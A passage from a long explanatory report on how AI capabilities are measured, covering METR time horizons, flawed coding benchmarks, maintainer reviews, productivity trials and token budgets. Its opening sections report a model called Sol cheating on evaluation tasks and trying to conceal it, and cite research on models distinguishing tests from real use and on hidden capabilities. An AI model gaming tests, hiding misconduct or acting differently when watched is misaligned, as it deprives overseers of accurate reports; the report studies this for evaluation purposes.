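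The third rule matters to a security team because a model that gets around the restrictions in a test might get around a company's restrictions too. But 270 hours is a misleading measure of that ability, because the hours assigned to a task are the time a person needs to do it properly. If a model solves a 20-hour task with a trick that would take a person one hour, its success shows that it can do the one-hour trick.

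The first and third rules do give rough limits for Sol's ability without cheating, just as proven successes and proven failures limited Patriot's success rate. One rule treats every cheating attempt as a task the model would have failed, and the other treats it as a task the model would have completed. Before allowing for statistical error, Sol's time horizon without cheating should be between 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, a range too wide to be very useful.

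With Patriot, the Army did not know what had happened to the warheads. METR knew what Sol had done in the attempts it flagged. The only thing it did not know was what Sol would have done otherwise, which no log can record. The problem also had a different source, because Sol itself took advantage of flaws in the test. A missile cannot do that, although people can build, fire or score one in ways that make it look better than it is.

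All three scores also depend on how well METR detects cheating. METR searches the attempts using language models, keywords and human readers, and several people then review anything suspicious. A cheating attempt that they miss counts as an ordinary success under every rule, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

### Prompts, wording and other evidence

Unlike the Army, METR can run its test again with different instructions. It believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, in addition to the model's own tendencies, though it published no figures for the size of the effect. An instruction to get the highest possible score presumably leaves more room for a trick than one that asks for a general solution and forbids looking for the tests. The cheating rate, like a benchmark score, therefore describes a model in a particular set-up.

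Better wording could turn some cheating attempts into honest successes, which would raise the horizon under the standard rule above 11.3 hours without any change in the model. Part of the apparent limit on Sol's ability may be under-elicitation.

METR could not determine from the horizon how capable Sol was, so it looked at Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and at the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not think that Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, or that Sol reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework.

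The strict score is at least compatible with this. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR had measured in February, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is weaker support because it is only an expectation about the next model. It is least reliable when a model breaks with it, which is the case a safety evaluator most needs to notice.

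OpenAI also had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI and METR could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, they would probably also have detected something more dangerous, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If a later model is caught misbehaving less, it might be more honest, or it might have learned to avoid detection. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests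 of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because something in the environment looks fake.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR tested public models on new and harder tasks, and found horizons of up to 27 hours where a program or an answer key can check the result. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

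The report's title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One practical reason is that to time a person on a 27-hour task, METR has to find a skilled professional who will work on it for more than three days. It also needs more than one timing to get a good average.

The doubling time is probably more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This difference is expected, because an error that doubles every human timing also doubles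 every horizon, which leaves the time between doublings unchanged. The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not check this.

However, a doubling in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a model can go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, METR's assumption of a steady rise in difficulty holds fairly well. Recent models are far above the range, so this mainly affects how to read the early part of the trend.

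METR also added tasks that require judgement and have no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers grade the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, and on evaluation design, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. Presumably a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to use. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

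### What a time horizon tells a user

METR says an eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can automate eight-hour jobs. But according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many posts sharing the graph imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

One reason is that METR times people who are new to each task. Somebody who has worked on a project for years may need 30 minutes for a job that takes a newcomer two hours, so a user who compares a two-hour horizon with their own working day will expect too much. The tasks are also mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Finally, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Models do worse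 on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

Data from inside the AI companies suggest that the difference can be large. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on such internal work with an estimated METR horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam uses estimates for each company's own models instead, the ratios are 33 and 41.

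The larger ratios are probably exaggerated. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from an index of benchmark scores, and METR's own best figure in November was 27 hours at the easier 50% level. If the 26.7 hours is replaced with the five hours that GPT-5's slope would give at 80%, OpenAI's ratio falls from 133 to about 25. The gap is still very large, but nobody knows how much of it comes from the models. Some of the tasks employees give a model may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses, whereas benchmark designers try to exclude such tasks.

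Even an accurate horizon for a user's own work would not show how much time the model saves. METR notes that this also requires measuring how long the user spends writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job by hand. Suppose a model completes a two-hour task half the time, and the user does the task from scratch whenever it fails. If prompting and checking take 20 minutes, the task takes 80 minutes on average (20 minutes plus half of two hours), so the user saves 40 minutes. If prompting and checking take an hour, the user saves nothing. METR's studies of programmers and code review suggest that checking is often a large part of the work.

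## Coding agents, from passing tests to saving time

Researchers have studied the effort of checking a model's work most directly in programming. A coding agent is a model in a harness that lets it read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Three common measures of a coding agent are whether its code passes automated tests, whether the software's maintainers would accept the code, and whether programmers finish their work sooner with it.

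Coding agents look less impressive at each step from passing tests to saving time, much as the Sparrow missile did between the factory and combat. Some of that decline is a real loss between the test and the user, but part of it occurs because later steps also judge the agents' work on criteria that earlier ones left out.

### Passing tests: SWE-bench Verified

From August 2024 the standard benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected from an older one. Each problem began as an issue, a user's report of a fault or a missing feature, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, the model receives the project's code and a description of the issue, finds the relevant files and edits them. A program then runs tests on the result.

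OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark grades a model's fix. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass before and after, and catch fixes that break something else. The model has no access to the tests and gets credit only if its fix passes all of them.

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

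The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests checked for things the description had left out. For example, one problem was based on a change in which a programmer fixed three faults. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

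About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description does not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number.

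The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that nobody could work out from the description, the model most likely to pass is one that was trained on the answer. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data, and it stopped reporting them. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. A model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it passes every sound one. This is possible partly because some tests let incomplete fixes through, which engineers reviewing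 the tasks chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The total score therefore contains errors in both directions, and it doesn't show how far they cancel out.

### Acceptance by maintainers

Even a perfect set of tests would not settle whether code gets merged into an open-source project, because that decision belongs to the maintainers, the programmers who look after the project. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change.

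Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether good work was failing the tests. These 31 changes covered 27 issues, and a valid change had failed on only one of those issues. METR therefore counted every change that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject.

This can be reconciled with OpenAI's audit, which found bad tests in more than half the problems it examined. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are likely to be concentrated. The failures METR examined included many by weaker models, which fail for ordinary reasons.

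Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR set a baseline by giving them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. On average, they rated these changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was presumably about finishing touches. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for instance, its adjusted rate would be 50%, meaning that they accepted its changes half as often as the human ones.

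After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score. Without it, the difference was 35 points. The underlying averages can be worked out from these two figures. If a is the unadjusted acceptance rate, then:

a ÷ 0.68 − a = 34.9 − 24.2

This gives an a of about 23%. The models passed the tests on roughly 58% of the problems, and maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

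The adjustment is based on only 47 reviews and on the assumption that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones. With so few reviews, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. A gap remains at any baseline in this range, but its size is less certain than the 24-point estimate suggests.

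The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting code that had passed the tests. Some changes did not properly fix the issue, some broke other parts of the project, and some were of poor quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. In the first two cases the tests had missed a fault, so the automated score was too high even as a measure of working code. The tests were never meant to detect the third problem, poor quality.

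The balance between these reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better than its predecessor overall, but it also produced more changes that passed the tests without fixing the issue. On many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, the next model, Claude Opus 4, passed them and fell short only on code quality. Its test results were therefore clearly better, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes.

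The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the reviewer comments on it. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and it thinks that better prompts and more elicitation could remove many of the problems. But METR also made the review easier for the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a contributor would normally have to supply.

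The study does not establish whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the difference falls to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only models that were the best available at release.

### FrontierCode and a stricter test

If maintainers care about more than working code, a benchmark can try to test for what they care about. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released such a benchmark in June 2026. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also wrote the grading criteria.

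Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score that also covers lesser matters, such as readability. Programs and language models do the grading. For example, to check that an agent's own tests are meaningful, the grader runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. The grader also checks whether the agent has edited files it had no reason to touch. A language model can also adapt the tests to the names used in the solution, which avoids the "get_annotation" problem.

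In one task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. A user would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed where warnings go, only the first line would move. The project's maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scores zero even though it works today.

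Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, made the standard stricter. The new version has 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code nearby, the agent should find and fix both. Cognition tested the same models on the new version and its predecessor:

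| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The same models score lower in the second column because the new version has larger tasks and stricter grading, and the published figures do not separate the two effects. The new version also spreads the models out. Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 are 10 points apart on the old version and 28 on the new one, so a buyer who saw only the old scores would have thought the choice between them mattered much less.

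The latest scores come from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at a medium one. At its highest setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the second-highest.

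Fable's score of 49.1% may differ from the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so at least 49.1% of the changes clear them all. But no maintainer reads the results. Cognition has turned the maintainers' judgement into rules, and a reviewer might object to something those rules don't cover.

FrontierCode 2.0 also gives agents informal, incomplete instructions and rewards those that succeed without corrections. Like METR's study, it therefore measures how good the first version is. An office that reviews the work and sends it back for changes would get better work from the same model.

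Employers can also test models directly against their own standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

### METR's timed trials

Neither tests nor reviews measure whether an agent saves anybody time. METR measured this in a randomised trial from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

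The result surprised METR, partly because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The finding applies to early-2025 tools, but people still quote it as if it described current ones.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and warns that the data are unreliable.

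| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. Both of the later estimates point to a saving, but both intervals include zero.

The warning is about who and what was missing from the trial. Many developers relied on AI and did not want to do half of their work without it, so some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to join. Those who declined probably expected the most from AI.

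Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total time from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

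METR (2026) therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the saving, though it adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected. It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the estimates. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and could not say how long a task had taken. Some said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. If the work done with AI was worse, whoever maintains the code will have to spend extra time on it, which offsets part of the saving.

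METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its own data very weak evidence for the size of the speedup. Some developers refused to take part in the trial unless they could use AI, a problem the Navy did not have when it tested the Sparrow missile.

A later study did not require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) gave every participant the same job, making a program for training a model run faster. Each participant was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

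Since METR chose the task, participants could not hold back tasks they disliked. But this was a pilot with a single task, making a program run faster, where success is easy to measure and an agent can try many variations. It also compares two models only with each other, so it does not show how much time either saves over working by hand, which the earlier trials tried to measure.

### From more code to more software

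Saving time on a task may not get the software to the person waiting for it any sooner. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using records of their programming, task lists and calendars. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, they could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output rose by less.

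At the firms using agents, code review caused the delay. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. This fits METR's finding that much of the code that passes tests does not satisfy a maintainer. In the terms of the Australian checklist, these firms had acquired a new major system without a matching increase in personnel and support. As a result, the software arrives later than the speed of the coding would suggest. A better model could reduce the delay, but so could more reviewers or a faster way to review.

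Counting code can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa still calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before and that the code is no more verbose, but verbosity was one of the maintainers' complaints. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

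### Three measures and three questions

It is tempting to line up the results as a single decline: about 80% on tests, about 50% on a maintainer's standard, and a time saving of perhaps 18% or 4%. The numbers do not belong together. They come from different models, tested at different times between August 2025 and November 2026, and the last pair measures a change in hours while the others are shares of a maximum score. The measures also count different things as success:

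| Measure | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The code passes tests written for the original fix | Readability, faults the tests miss, people's time |
| Maintainer review | A maintainer would merge the first version | The value of a version that needs small repairs |
| Timed trial | People finish the task sooner | Differences in quality, work nobody would do by hand |

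METR's code-review study is the clearest case of a changed scoring rule, because maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests had scored. The Sparrow missile differs in that one that worked when it left the factory could break before a pilot fired it, whereas the code did not change between the tests and the review. The Patriot is a closer military parallel, since its success rate depended on whether the Army counted a Scud pushed off course as a kill. In the notation used earlier, a change of scoring rule alters M, the measured capability, but not the model.

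The lower figure still matters. A project that needs mergeable code should go by the maintainers' verdict, and anyone who read the test score as a forecast of merged code expected too much. But the remedy may be better-informed readers or a round of revision rather than a more capable model.

An agent with a low acceptance rate can also save a useful amount of time. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to write a change by hand and ten minutes to review the agent's first version. A third of these versions are acceptable, a third need 15 minutes of tidying, and a third are useless, so the maintainer writes those changes by hand. The average time per change is 10 + 15 ÷ 3 + 60 ÷ 3, or 35 minutes, which saves 25 minutes even though the maintainer rejects two versions out of three. If review takes 35 minutes instead of ten, the saving disappears with no change in the acceptance rate. Converting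 between acceptance rate and time saved therefore requires knowing how long review and repair take.

Some work falls outside all three. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that the company's engineers could not feasibly have done without the model. If that is right, a trial that compares completion times with and without the model cannot include these migrations, because there is no time without the model to measure.

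### Users' own estimates

METR's first trial is the best reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them, although these are much easier to collect than measurements. The 16 developers were experienced and were judging work they had just done, yet on average they overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Tasks had taken 19% longer with AI, so they must have thought it was saving them roughly 20%.

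METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

The two answers can reasonably differ because AI makes some tasks so quick that people start doing them for the first time. A researcher might build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of the two days it would have taken by hand, and truthfully report an enormous gain in speed. But if the display was never worth two days of work, the researcher has not gained two days' worth of value. Estimates of speed will therefore tend to exceed estimates of value, even if everyone remembers perfectly.

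Respondents' memories may also be unreliable. They estimated that the value of their work in March 2025 was 1.3 times what it would have been without AI, but that month falls in the middle of METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other, though they are somewhat hard to reconcile.

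METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could find public examples of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the earlier error, or they may have overcorrected for it. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

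Correcting the estimates with a fixed discount would not be safe. The 40-point error comes from 16 people using tools from early 2025, and nobody knows whether today's users make an error of the same size. METR knows of no other study that has collected both estimates and experimental measurements from the same people. Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time. Subtracting 40 points would reduce that to 27% less time, a plausible-looking speed-up of about 1.4 times.

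Testimonials that accompany a new model are even weaker evidence, because the seller chooses them. At the launch of Fable 5.2, an engineer at the software company Vercel told Anthropic that the model had finished in a few days projects that had taken weeks with other models. Franzen suggests that engineering teams record for themselves how long a change takes to get through review and how often somebody has to redirect the agent. For surveys, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge employees' gains more accurately than the employees do.

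## When the test score understates the model

Most of the scores so far were too high as forecasts of what people would get from a model. A score can also be too low as a measure of the model itself, so that M, the measured capability, is below C, the capability ceiling. Somebody with better tools, more money or more patience than the tester may then get results that the test did not predict. A company that bought the model for office work will benefit, but a safety team that approved its release because the model failed a test of dangerous skills has made a serious mistake.

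### Why evaluators call a score a lower bound

A tester learns more from a model's success than from its failure. If the model finds the flaw in a program without cheating, the tester knows it can find that flaw. If it fails, the tester knows only that this prompt, with these tools and this budget, did not produce the answer. Evaluators therefore often report a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

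*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give such answers, even if no one has found that prompt. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. In a test of French word translation, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. To show that a model lacks a capability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, which is practically impossible.

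People who use the model after release also have advantages over the tester. There are far more of them, and they have years instead of weeks. Token prices tend to fall, so a budget that was extravagant during the test may become routine. Other people build better tools, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone with enough computing power can train it further.

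The lower bound can fail through luck on a small test, as well as through cheating or answers seen in training.

### Prompts, harnesses and further training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare elicitation methods. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a reading test are not the same improvement, so they converted each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

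Most of the surveyed methods improved benchmark scores as much as using over 5 times the training compute would have, and some as much as using over 20 times. Prompting a model to reason step by step was equivalent to more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks, but running the model took about ten times as much compute. Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute on tests of facts and mathematics, and took only about 0.1% of the compute used in the original training. Having a second program pick the best of 100 solutions was equivalent to more than 26 times the training compute on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

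Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single one. The figures are also out of date. Many current models reason at length by default, so a prompt telling them to think step by step presumably adds much less than it did in 2023.

Prompts can still change what a model does. The medical chatbots that Hua and colleagues tested in July 2026 stopped giving premature self-care advice after receiving a short instruction to ask questions first, without needing any new medical knowledge.

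The evidence on harnesses looks contradictory. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a comparison in which one model's pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the harness. But *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found differences of only 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses running the same model, and most of those could have been due to chance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models did not give longer time horizons than METR's general-purpose harnesses, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

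A likely explanation is that switching to a competent harness helps a lot if the old one was poor, but little if it was already competent. If so, a tester who has used a well-made harness doesn't need to worry much about this source of error, though the three comparisons differ too much in their tasks and models to confirm this.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the number of tokens used per solved task also differed between harnesses, by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, an inefficient harness may therefore run out of tokens on tasks that a more efficient one would finish.

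Further training can raise a model's score more than a new harness can. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that his team raised the average evaluation score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, from 35 to 48 between two versions without changing most of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage. Lambert compares this to Formula 1 teams, which start the season with a new chassis and engine and then gain more from adjustments during the year. The average does not show how much of the 13-point gain came from ability the first version already had and how much came from ability the extra training added.

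### Larger budgets

The best recent evidence of under-elicitation concerns token budgets, and much of it comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models released since November 2025 can make productive use of a bigger budget. Testers used to assume that a bigger budget would mostly produce more failed attempts, because earlier models got stuck or lost track of what they had done. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

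On these tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, adding about 5.4 points each time, so the next 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens.

Even so, a single attempt at the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. A test of 100 tasks with five attempts at each would cost about $5,000 per model, which explains why testers set limits. But an attacker who cares about one target needs to pay for only a few attempts.

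A budget limit does most damage to the measurement of long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens a model needs rise almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. On the fitted curves, a task ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. (AISI uses the horizon at 80% success, so these hours are not comparable with METR's usual ones.)

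The limit also distorts the trend. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low limit holds their scores down the most. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so horizons doubled in about five-eighths of the time. METR's doubling time barely changed when ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human timings, but the error from a low token limit is more troublesome because it grows as models improve.

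More tokens do not help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers, gives results for six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave the models more tokens than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
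|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

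The last two columns overlap because writing another answer also uses tokens, so they should not be added together. The margins on the two largest budget gains are wide, at 11 and 10 points.

The programming results seem to conflict with *More compute, more capability*, which reports a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. But the paper measures that gain from a starting budget of 1 million tokens, and testers often allow many times that. On these two benchmarks, the higher limits in common use already capture most of the gain from longer attempts.

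HealthBench shows that a flat curve doesn't prove a model has reached its ceiling. Increasing the number of tokens from 16,000 to 10 million made almost no difference, but letting the models give several answers raised the share of good answers by 14 percentage points.

### One success in five, or five in five

The gain from repeated answers depends on who chooses among them. The AISI researchers counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was correct. When they counted only the first answer or only the last, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who could not tell which answer was better would not get the full 14 points.

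Suppose that a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time, and that its attempts are independent. In five attempts:

- chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99
- chance of five successes = 0.6⁵ = 0.08

The 99% figure applies to a user who can check answers, such as a programmer with reliable tests or a mathematician whose software verifies proofs. That user can try again until an answer works, which takes 1.7 attempts on average. If the user has to rely on every answer, for instance because the model carries out five steps of a process unsupervised, the relevant figure is 8%. Someone who knows only the 60% score could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate what the same model will do for a particular user.

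Many users can check answers, but not perfectly. Suppose a model answers correctly on 60% of attempts, and a user accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in five. Then 8% of attempts produce a wrong answer that the user accepts. If the user stops at the first accepted answer, it will be correct 60 ÷ 68, or 88%, of the time. Allowing more attempts would not raise that figure, but a better check would.

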